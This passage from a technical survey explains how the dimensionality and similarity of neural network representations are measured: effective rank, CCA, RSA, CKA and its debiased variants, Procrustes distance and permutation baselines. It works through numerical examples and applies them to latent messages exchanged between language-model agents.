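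| Comparison | Rows | Original prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one model | 50 | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Between model averages | 15 | 6.47 | 8.14 |
| All answers pooled | 750 | 43.7 | 120.2 |

The new prompt raised the within-model value by 66% and the pooled value by 175%, so reporting only one of these figures would give a very different impression from reporting only the other. Part of the gap between the levels comes from the number of rows, since 15 averages cannot have an effective rank above 15, while 750 answers can have a much higher one. Drawing 50 answers at random from the pool would show how much of the difference between 17.4 and 43.7 remains at equal size. The increases after the new prompt compare equal numbers of rows, so the row limit does not explain them, although it may limit the smaller ones.

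### Profiles across layers

How dimensionality changes from layer to layer depends on what each row of the matrix represents. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio rises towards the middle layers and then falls. They cite Skean and colleagues for the same pattern in matrix entropy, but the "compression valley" that Skean and colleagues described is the opposite pattern, a fall followed by a rise.

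The choice of rows could explain the difference. The valley appears when the rows are the tokens of a single prompt, including the first token, whose vector is very long. Chun and colleagues used one row per sentence, taken from its last token, so their matrix contained no such first token. A middle layer could therefore place different sentences along many directions while one token dominates the spectrum of each sentence.

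Training also changes the profile. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracked the effective rank of hidden states while a pretrained 28-layer language model learned to process time series. Early and late layers lost rank while middle layers gained it. The average over all layers fell only moderately, and alone it would have hidden these opposite changes. In a model of the same design trained from random weights, rank collapsed throughout the network. When the researchers gave the pretrained model text again after this training, the rank of its hidden states had dropped sharply, which they interpret as forgetting of directions specific to language.

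### Phases during training

A language model's prediction error falls steadily during pretraining, but its effective rank does not change in one direction. Li and colleagues measured it at many checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For their main results they fed each checkpoint 15,000 web texts and kept the final hidden state of each text's last token. They found three phases:

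1. Effective rank collapses quickly while the learning rate is still rising. Models at this stage produce repetitive text.
2. It then grows by a factor of two to three. During this phase, the models' predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
3. Finally it falls again, as variance concentrates in the leading directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, occurs in this phase.

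The large OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training, so the sequence may continue. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B using a different measure of dimension, computed from the later half of the layers on 96 documents. The measured dimension dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training.

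Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model, which suggests a cause. Common classes separate first, and the representation expands as the model becomes more confident about them. Rare classes separate later. Because the model has fewer dimensions than classes, it reuses existing directions for them, and the largest directions grow fastest. The final compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for every class. Real language models meet both conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. However, the derivation ignores attention and nonlinear layers.

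Training after pretraining can raise or lower effective rank. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and during preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. These stages change the model's behavior as well as the geometry of its representations, so a difference in rank between two models may reflect their training recipes more than the information either can transfer.

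### RankMe and downstream accuracy

The idea that a higher effective rank indicates a better representation comes in large part from *RankMe*, by Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022). They studied image models trained without labels, whose developers have no direct way to tell whether training has gone well. Their score is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank with a tiny constant added to each share for numerical stability. They computed it on 25,600 images for each of 110 models, which were trained with five methods, and compared it with the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the models' representations across eleven datasets.

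Within a given method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy. Choosing training settings by rank alone gave results close to choosing them with labels. One motivation for using rank was Cover's theorem, which implies that a linear classifier can separate its training examples more easily when they occupy more dimensions.

Garrido and colleagues described high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car images, one method's best model did not have the highest rank. They also advised comparing only runs of the same method, because other factors also affect accuracy.

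The link between higher effective rank and better performance has not generally held in language models. Across checkpoints of six Pythia and OLMo-2 models, Li and colleagues found that SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. They also call their measure RankMe, but they compute it from covariance eigenvalues, so it uses squared singular values. They followed single models through training, whereas Garrido and colleagues compared finished models. Accuracy improves over training for many reasons, and rank falls during the last phase, so the negative correlation does not show that lower rank improves accuracy.

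Their results for reinforcement learning show that even the sign of the relationship can depend on how one measures performance. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model had a lower effective rank than the model it started from. It solved more problems than the starting model when both were allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when both were allowed 256.

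## Measuring similarity between two representations

Effective rank describes a single representation, so comparing a sender's states with a receiver's requires measures that use both state matrices. Let *X* and *Y* be these matrices, with centered columns and one row for each of the same *n* inputs. They may have different numbers of columns.

In the following example, two models process four inputs:

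| Input | First model (*X*) | Second model (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.41, 1) | (1, 1.41) |
| B | (1.41, −1) | (1, −1.41) |
| C | (−1.41, 1) | (−1, 1.41) |
| D | (−1.41, −1) | (−1, −1.41) |

In both models, the points are the corners of a rectangle with sides of 2 and 2.83. The nearest neighbor of A is B in the first model and C in the second. The two spectra are identical, so every measure of dimensionality gives the same value for both models. Common similarity measures give this pair scores ranging from 0 to 1, because they are invariant to different transformations.

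### Invariance

Choosing a measure means deciding which differences between representations don't matter. Klabunde and colleagues list the main changes that a measure may ignore:

- reordering the columns;
- rotating or reflecting the whole set of points, which preserves every distance and angle;
- multiplying every entry by the same positive number;
- adding the same vector to every row, which centering cancels;
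- applying any invertible linear transformation, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear transformations. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, favored ignoring them in order to compare layers and networks whose neurons have no natural correspondence. The usual argument for ignoring them is that the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and a different weight matrix could undo the transformation exactly.

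Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised two objections, the first of which is mathematical. If two matrices of the same size have at least as many columns as rows, and each has linearly independent rows, some invertible transformation turns one into the other. A measure that ignores such transformations must give all of these matrices the same score. A message of 40 latent steps, each a vector of 1,536 numbers, has far more columns than rows.

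Their other objection is that the sizes of the directions matter. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along directions with the most variance, and networks that start from different random values develop similar large directions. A measure that ignores stretching cannot distinguish a pair of networks that agree only in their large directions from a pair that agree only in their small ones. Kornblith and colleagues therefore recommend a measure that ignores rotation and uniform rescaling, but not arbitrary linear transformations.

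They reject mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence, for a similar reason. It doesn't change under any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so it doesn't measure how the layers differ.

For latent messages, the right similarity measure also depends on the receiver. A trained adapter can undo a rotation between two models. In LatentMAS, however, the receiver uses the sender's cache directly, and the receiver's fixed weights only fit the original coordinates. An arbitrary rotation would make the cache unusable, but any measure that ignores rotation would still give the original and rotated caches a perfect similarity score.

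### CCA and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) tests whether two representations can produce the same patterns across inputs. It takes a weighted sum of the columns of *X*, which gives one number per input, and does the same for *Y*. It chooses both sets of weights to make the correlation between the two sums as high as possible. This is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Each later pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the process continues until the narrower matrix has no columns left. With *p* columns in the narrower matrix, the usual scores are:

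mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_*p*) / *p*

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_*p*²) / *p*

In the example, the first column of *X* is 1.41 times the first column of *Y*, so their correlation is 1. The second columns also have a correlation of 1, so both scores are 1.

Raghu and colleagues treat each column as a vector with one entry per input, so the columns of a layer together span a subspace. CCA compares the two layers' subspaces and ignores how much each representation varies along the directions within them. If a message has 40 linearly independent rows and far more columns, its columns span a 39-dimensional subspace after centering, and this subspace is the same for every such message. All 39 canonical correlations between two such messages therefore equal 1, whatever the messages contain.

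Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the highest-variance directions of each representation, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and computes the mean CCA of what remains. Raghu and colleagues argued that many of the low-variance directions it drops are mostly noise. In an image classifier, 25 directions chosen by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer. In the example, SVCCA also gives 1, because neither direction has low enough variance to be dropped.

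In language models, the threshold can make SVCCA discard directions that carry information. In the earlier example of 200 perpendicular tokens, making the first token 1,000 times longer puts more than 99.9% of the variance in one direction, so SVCCA would discard the directions of the other 199 tokens. The SciQ experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that small directions are not just noise, because models performed almost as well without their ten largest directions.

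Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights each direction's correlation by how much of the original representation that direction accounts for. The weights come from only one of the two matrices, so swapping *X* and *Y* can change the score.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, tabulates the dissimilarity between every pair of rows in each representation. The score is the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.

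The method leaves open how to compare rows and how to compare the tables. Klabunde and colleagues note that the original version used Pearson correlation for the rows and Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, for the tables. With Pearson correlation between rows, a rotation can change the score, because the correlation subtracts each row's average over its columns and a rotation changes that average. Rotation doesn't change the Euclidean distances between rows, so using them avoids this problem.

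The example has six pairs of inputs, with these Euclidean distances:

| Pairs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 2 | 2.83 |
| A–C and B–D | 2.83 | 2 |
| A–D and B–C | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The models agree on which pairs are farthest apart but disagree on which are closest. The Spearman correlation is 0.5.

### Deriving linear CKA

Linear CKA also compares tables of pairs, but it fills them with inner products. The calculation has three steps after centering:

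1. Compute the Gram matrices *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. The entry *K*ᵢⱼ is the inner product of rows *i* and *j* of *X*. Rotating the rows leaves it unchanged, because a rotation preserves inner products.
2. Multiply each entry of *K* by the matching entry of *L* and add up the products. The sum is large when both models give large inner products of the same sign to the same pairs.
3. Divide by the lengths of the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. This removes the effect of uniform rescaling.

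CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices. In the example, the inner products of A with A, B, C and D are 3, 1, −1 and −3 in the first model and 3, −1, 1 and −3 in the second. The products of corresponding entries sum to 9 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 16, and the squares in each list sum to 20. The other three rows of the matrices give the same totals, so CKA is 64/(√80 × √80) = 0.8.

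Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent formula that uses columns. If ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix *A*, then:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every column of *X* and every column of *Y*. This version takes less memory and compute when there are many rows. For 100,000 tokens, a Gram matrix has 10 billion entries, while *X*ᵀ*X* for a model with 1,536 columns has about 2.4 million.

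### Why CKA and CCA disagree

A third formula shows how CKA differs from CCA. Any Gram matrix is a weighted sum of perpendicular directions across the inputs, and the weights are the squared singular values of the representation. Let λᵢ and **u**ᵢ be the weights and unit directions of *K*, and μⱼ and **v**ⱼ those of *L*:

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(**u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

Mean squared CCA uses the same overlaps (**u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)² but gives each one a weight of 1, then divides their sum by *p*.

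In the example, one direction separates A and B from C and D, and the other separates A and C from B and D. The first model weights these directions 2 to 1, and the second weights them 1 to 2. CKA is therefore (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. CCA gives (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, because both models span the same two directions.

The score of 1 is appropriate for asking whether a linear map could convert one representation into the other, as when a trained adapter connects two models. The score of 0.8 is more useful for asking whether the same distinctions dominate both representations. That question matters when nothing rescales the directions before the receiver uses them, or when the message is noisy, since stretching a small direction also amplifies its noise.

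CKA and RSA are much more closely related. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. The example shows why. In the first model, the squared distances from A to the four inputs are 0, 4, 8 and 12. Subtracting their average gives −6, −2, 2 and 6, which is −2 times A's row of the Gram matrix. The cosine between the two models' tables of centered squared distances, including each input's zero distance to itself, is again 0.8. The equivalence holds for linear and nonlinear variants, according to *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025).

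### Kernel CKA

Kernel CKA replaces the inner products with another measure of similarity between rows. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

*k* = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

Here *d* is the distance between two rows. The kernel is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as *d* grows. With a small σ, only very close neighbors count. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so uniform rescaling doesn't change the score. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that the centering step subtracts row and column averages from each kernel table.

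The numerator of CKA is proportional to the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. With suitable kernels, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the two sets are independent, but the linear version can miss nonlinear relationships. Kornblith and colleagues stress that HSIC does not estimate mutual information, so a CKA of 0.8 does not mean that two representations share 80% of their information.

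### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance compares the points themselves. It rotates or reflects one representation until it fits the other as closely as possible, and then measures the remaining difference:

Procrustes distance = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖, over all rotations and reflections *Q*

= √(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2*S*), where *S* is the sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*

If the widths differ, a researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, as *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) describes. In the example, no rotation improves the fit. Each point of *Y* stays about 0.59 from its counterpart in *X*, and the total distance is 1.17.

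This number depends on the overall scale of the representations. The angular version, which does not, is the angle whose cosine is *S* / (‖*X*‖‖*Y*‖). Here the cosine is 0.94 and the angle is about 19 degrees. A cosine of 0.94 can't be compared directly with a CKA of 0.8, because the two measures are on different scales.

Procrustes distance adds up the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*, while CKA adds up their squares, so CKA gives more weight to large shared directions. Suppose two messages share one direction with a squared singular value of 10. Each also has 20 private directions with squared singular values of 1, all perpendicular to everything in the other message. The measures then differ widely:

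| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100/120 = 0.83 |
| Procrustes cosine | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1/21 = 0.05 |

Harvey and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for suitably normalized representations. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the Gram matrices are close, but the converse holds only when the difference between the Gram matrices is confined to a few directions.

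Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two representations can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that the usual CCA, RSA and CKA scores lack this property, which many clustering methods rely on. One remedy is to convert a cosine score such as CKA to an angle, so that 0.8 becomes about 37 degrees. If a sender's states have a CKA of 0.8 with an adapter's output, and that output has a CKA of 0.8 with the receiver's states, the sender's and receiver's states could be up to about 74 degrees apart, which corresponds to a CKA of 0.28.

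The set of allowed transformations can be narrowed or widened. Williams and colleagues get a stricter measure by allowing only reorderings of the columns, so that each neuron in one network must match a single neuron in the other. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends this to networks of different widths. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before the rotation gives a looser measure, whose angular version is the arccosine of mean CCA.

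### Nearest-neighbor overlap

Neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs lie closest together. For each input, a researcher finds its *k* nearest neighbors in both representations, divides the number of neighbors the two sets share by the number of different inputs across both sets, and averages the result over inputs. If two sets of ten neighbors share six, they contain 14 different inputs, so the overlap is 6/14 ≈ 0.43.

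The choice of *k* can determine the result. In the example, the overlap is 0 at *k* = 1 because each input has a different nearest neighbor in the two models. At *k* = 2 it is 1, because A's two nearest neighbors are B and C in both models, and the same holds for the other inputs. Reporting the overlap for several values of *k* would reveal this sensitivity.

Two representations can have perfect neighbor overlap at every *k* and still have a low CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves this with a transformation that changes all distances but preserves their order. As the transformation becomes more extreme, all distances between inputs become nearly equal, and CKA with the original representation approaches √(PR / (*m* − 1)), where PR is the original's participation ratio and *m* is the number of inputs. With 401 inputs and a participation ratio of 4, the limit is 0.1. Neighbor overlap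 would suit a search task that uses only the order of the distances, but not a receiver whose attention weights depend on the actual inner products.

### The layer-matching experiment

CKA became popular largely because of a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labeled pictures, starting each network from different random values. For each layer of one network, they used a similarity measure to find the most similar layer of another, and counted the match as correct if the two layers had the same position. The test left out the output layer, leaving nine layers to choose from, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

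They repeated the test with 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences on ten transformers they had trained to translate English into German. Each network has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The transformer results below use the states after each sublayer adds its output to the running total, because these are the closest equivalent to the hidden states in latent messages.

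| Measure | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Linear regression here means predicting each column of one representation from the columns of the other and recording the share of variance explained.

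On the image networks, CKA found the corresponding layer in nearly every case, while the CCA-based measures did about as well as guessing or worse. Changing SVCCA's variance threshold did not help. The CCA-based measures probably failed because the layers of these networks differ greatly in width. A wide layer spans a larger subspace, so almost any other layer correlates well with it, whether or not the two correspond. CCA worked well on the transformer, whose layers all have the same width.

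The transformer results are more relevant to language models, and they do not support linear CKA as the default, since only linear regression did worse on these states. Each sublayer changes the running total by a limited amount, so neighboring sublayers may share their largest directions and differ mainly in small ones, which have little effect on linear CKA. The ranking also varied with the point of measurement. Linear CKA rose from 78.6% just before the step that multiplies each column by its own learned factor to 95.6% just after it. Mean squared CCA scored 87.8% at both points because it does not depend on the scale of individual columns.

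The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar, which is reasonable for networks with identical designs. It shows only whether a measure ranks layers correctly, not what a particular score, such as 0.8, means.

### Effective number of shared dimensions

A similarity score does not show how many directions two representations have in common. Two messages that each vary along the same single direction have a CKA of 1, and so do two messages that vary equally along the same 50 directions. Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, combine similarity with dimensionality in one quantity, the effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD). If PR(*X*) and PR(*Y*) are the participation ratios, it equals:

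ENSD = CKA × √(PR(*X*) × PR(*Y*))

If a representation is compared with itself, CKA is 1, so the ENSD equals the representation's participation ratio. In the example with four inputs, both participation ratios are 3²/5 = 1.8, so the ENSD is 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. If all the directions have equal variance and each is either fully shared or perpendicular to everything in the other representation, the ENSD equals the number of shared directions.

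Giaffar and colleagues compared the ENSD with a count of significant canonical correlations on synthetic data with ten directions in each dataset:

| Shared directions | Variance | ENSD | CCA count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Equal | 10 | 10 |
| All ten | Decaying | 3.4 | 10 |
| Five | Equal | 5 | 5 |
| The five largest | Decaying | 3.1 | 5 |
| The five smallest | Decaying | 0.1 | 5 |

The CCA count finds every shared direction, however small, while the ENSD depends on how much variance the shared directions account for.

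With unequal variances, though, the ENSD can differ from the number of shared directions. The messages with one shared direction and 20 private ones each have a participation ratio of 30²/120 = 7.5, so their ENSD is 0.83 × 7.5 = 6.25. The private directions raise the participation ratios, and the large shared direction keeps CKA high. A claim that two agents share about six dimensions would therefore need support from the individual canonical correlations or from the overlaps between their main directions.

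### Choosing a measure

Recent work often reports several measures together. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) uses linear CKA with a correction for small samples as its main measure. The correction matters because the ordinary estimate is highly sensitive to the ratio of columns to rows. The paper also uses Procrustes alignment and a comparison of distance rankings, and notes that a CKA of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the structure is correct.

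All the measures below require rows that match input by input.

| Measure | What it ignores | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation; translation | Many more rows than columns | Could a linear map convert one representation into the other? |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform rescaling, translation | A variance threshold; more rows than retained directions | Do the main directions span the same space? |
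| RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation | Rotation, translation, and any change that preserves the order of the distances | A table of distances for each representation | Do both representations rank pairs of inputs in the same order? |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling, translation | Centering; a correction when rows are few | Do the same distinctions between inputs dominate both? |
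| RBF CKA | Rotation, translation, and uniform rescaling if σ follows the median distance | A choice of σ | Are the same inputs close together, at the scale set by σ? |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation; translation after centering; uniform rescaling in the angular version | Equal widths, or added columns of zeros | How far apart are matching points after the best rotation? |
| Neighbor overlap with Euclidean distances | Any change that preserves each input's *k* nearest neighbors | A choice of *k* | Does each input have the same neighbors in both? |
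| ENSD | Rotation, uniform rescaling, translation | Centering; a check for unequal variances | Roughly how much dimensionality do the two share? |

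## Sampling bias and baselines for similarity scores

Two unrelated representations should have a CKA near 0, but with few inputs and wide hidden states their score is close to 1. For *n* inputs and independent random features, with *p* and *q* columns and equal variance in every direction:

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + *n*/*p*)(1 + *n*/*q*))

When two representations are unrelated and each has 4,096 columns, their CKA score is 0.976 with 100 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. This value is called the null baseline, and a CKA score is hard to interpret without it.

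### Where the baseline comes from

Suppose every entry of *X* and *Y* is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix *K* is the inner product of a row of *X* with itself, which is about *p*. The other entries average 0, and their squares average *p*. The same holds for *L* with *q* in place of *p*.

In the numerator of CKA, the *n* diagonal products add up to about *npq*, while the other products cancel out on average. The squared entries of *K* add up to about *np*² + *n*²*p*, so:

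CKA ≈ *npq* / √((*np*² + *n*²*p*)(*nq*² + *n*²*q*))

Dividing the top and bottom by *npq* gives the formula above. The high score comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. With 4,096 columns, the diagonal entries are about 4,096 and the others are typically about 64, so any two such matrices look alike.

This also hides real differences in similarity. If two representations of this kind have a true CKA of 0.25, their expected score with 100 inputs is 0.982, only 0.006 above the baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for a fixed number of inputs, the score of two partly related representations approaches 1 as their width grows, whatever their true CKA.

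Some other measures have much lower baselines. RSA stays near 0 for unrelated data because it leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. Neighbor overlap, if defined as the number of shared neighbors divided by *k*, has a baseline of *k*/(*n* − 1). For ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is about 0.01, regardless of width.

### Lower baselines in real data

Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the baseline. The derivation still works if the rows have similar lengths. Each squared diagonal entry is then about the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues, and the other squared entries average the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The ratio of these two quantities is the participation ratio (PR), so it takes the place of the number of columns:

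CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + *n*/PR(*X*))(1 + *n*/PR(*Y*)))

The participation ratio equals the number of columns only when all directions have equal variance. If the ratio is 50 for both matrices, 100 inputs give a baseline of 0.33 instead of 0.976. The formula requires the true participation ratio, which the uncorrected estimate understates when there are few inputs.

Alex Murphy and colleagues found a difference of this kind in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which compares image-recognition networks with brain recordings. Random matrices had higher CKA with the networks than shuffled brain recordings did. The result was the same when the random data matched the mean and variance of each recorded location. Correlations between locations would explain this, because they concentrate the variance in fewer directions.

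### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal terms. Simply deleting them from the centered Gram matrices isn't enough, because centering has already mixed each row with all the others. The estimator therefore starts from the uncentered Gram matrices, sets their diagonals to zero, and does the centering with two extra terms. If *kᵢ* and *lᵢ* are the sums of row *i* in the two resulting matrices:

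HSIC = [Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ − 2 Σ *kᵢlᵢ* / (*n* − 2) + (Σ *kᵢ*)(Σ *lᵢ*) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

Debiased CKA uses this estimate of HSIC in both the numerator and the denominator, and it needs at least four inputs. For unrelated representations it averages about 0, so individual scores can be negative. Debiasing removes the inflation but not the random error, which has a standard deviation of roughly √2/*n*, or 0.014 with 100 inputs.

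Le Song and colleagues had derived the HSIC estimator years earlier, and Kornblith and colleagues added it to an updated version of their 2019 paper, but many researchers kept using ordinary CKA. Murphy and colleagues showed the consequences, first by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns (the formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

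The next test used brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. Ordinary CKA between the scans and the networks was only slightly higher with the correct images than with shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was near 0 for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correct ones. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas of the brain best match early network layers. In magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was again positive, but debiased CKA showed no similarity.

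### When the columns are also a sample

Debiased CKA treats the inputs as a sample and the columns as complete. In neuroscience the columns are a sample too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. Its denominator compares each representation with itself and so includes products of a neuron with itself, which make it too large. The numerator has no such products if the two sets of neurons are different. With *p* and *q* as the numbers of recorded neurons:

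debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (PR(*X*) − 1)/*p*)(1 + (PR(*Y*) − 1)/*q*))

Their estimator leaves out terms that repeat a neuron, as well as terms that repeat an input. They tested it on two simulated populations with a true CKA of 1 and a dimensionality of 300. With 200 neurons recorded from each, the formula predicts a debiased CKA of 0.40. The new estimate stayed close to 1, even with few neurons.

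For language models, where every column is available, debiased CKA is usually a better choice than the estimator from Chun and colleagues. On synthetic data with a shared signal and added noise, Gröger and colleagues found that Chun's estimator stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA, probably because it removes noise that is independent in each column. A receiver would get that noise along with the signal.

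### A distance instead of a ratio

Like the corrected participation ratio, CKA keeps a small bias even after these corrections, because it is a ratio. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA can exist. They study the distance between the two centered Gram matrices instead, after dividing each matrix by its number of columns:

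CKD² = HSIC(*X*, *X*) + HSIC(*Y*, *Y*) − 2 HSIC(*X*, *Y*)

CKA is built from the same three terms, but CKD² only adds and subtracts them, so unbiased estimates of the terms give an unbiased estimate of the whole. This also makes it possible to bound the error:

variance < *C* × (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/*n* + 1/*p* + 1/*q*

The bound shrinks at the same rate however complex the inputs are. It is also tighter for similar representations. When the true distance is 0, the typical error shrinks in proportion to ε instead of √ε.

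Because ε is a sum, the smallest sample limits accuracy. With 100 neurons on each side, increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers ε only from 0.021 to 0.020. Xiong and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern in random networks, trained image networks and recordings from monkeys. They recommend sampling similar numbers of inputs and neurons.

The distance has no fixed maximum and changes if one representation is multiplied by 2. When activations are large, the constant *C* grows with the eighth power of their size, so the bound may be very loose for hidden states with massive activations. Xiong and colleagues chose the measure because its errors are easier to analyze, but do not recommend it over CKA in general.

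### Unreliable observations

A score can also be too low because the inputs are noisy. If several people describe the same picture, each mentions different details, and a language model's hidden states depend on which description it reads. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates this effect from real disagreement between an image or video model and a language model:

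observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability(*X*) × reliability(*Y*)

The corrected CKA compares the average representation of each scene over all its possible descriptions. Reliability is the size of the covariance matrix of these averages divided by the size of the covariance matrix for single descriptions, and it lies between 0 and 1. Two descriptions per scene are enough to estimate it, because the covariance between their representations reflects only what they share.

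If the model is right, a researcher should be able to use two captions to predict how much CKA rises when more are averaged. On 5,000 video clips, the mean error of the predictions for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions was at most 0.004, within the tolerance of 0.03 that Kutlu had set in advance. An earlier test on photographs failed because the uncertainty intervals extended beyond 0.03, although the mean errors were only 0.009 to 0.014.

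The correction changed the ranking of models on the video clips. Before the correction, MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, scored 0.097 above the best of three language models with about 7 billion parameters. Its reliability for a single caption was 0.577, compared with 0.350 for Pythia-6.9B. After the correction, MiniLM scored 0.516 and Pythia-6.9B scored 0.546.

For latent messages, the equivalent would be to give the sender the same task in several wordings. This might show that low CKA between two senders reflects sensitivity to wording. However, the corrected score describes averages over many wordings, while a receiver gets only one message.

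### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the baseline from the data, without any formula:

1. Compute the score with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that they no longer match the inputs of the other, and recompute the score.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

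The result is a *p*-value. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling leaves the spectrum of each matrix unchanged, so the test automatically accounts for uneven variance.

Gröger and colleagues also use the shuffled scores to rescale the real one. If τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and the real score taken together, the calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, τ would be about 0.977 and the calibrated score about 0.23. The method works for any measure with a known maximum, including those that have no debiased version.

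When a researcher searches for the best-matching layers, the baseline must account for the number of pairs compared. Two models with 28 and 36 layers have 1,008 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,008 chance scores is well above a typical one. For each shuffle, the researcher should apply it to every layer, recompute the scores for all pairs, and record the highest. In simulations with unrelated data, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced inflated scores.

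The test shows whether the score depends on how the rows are paired. A small *p*-value does not mean that the similarity is large, and it does not identify what the representations share. Two models could pass because both encode text length.

The test also assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but neighboring tokens in a passage are not. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling within groups or swapping whole groups. This matters for LatCom's latent steps, where shared timing can raise CKA. Shuffling single steps would destroy the timing along with any shared content, so timing alone could produce a small *p*-value. Swapping whole sequences between problems would preserve the timing.

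### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

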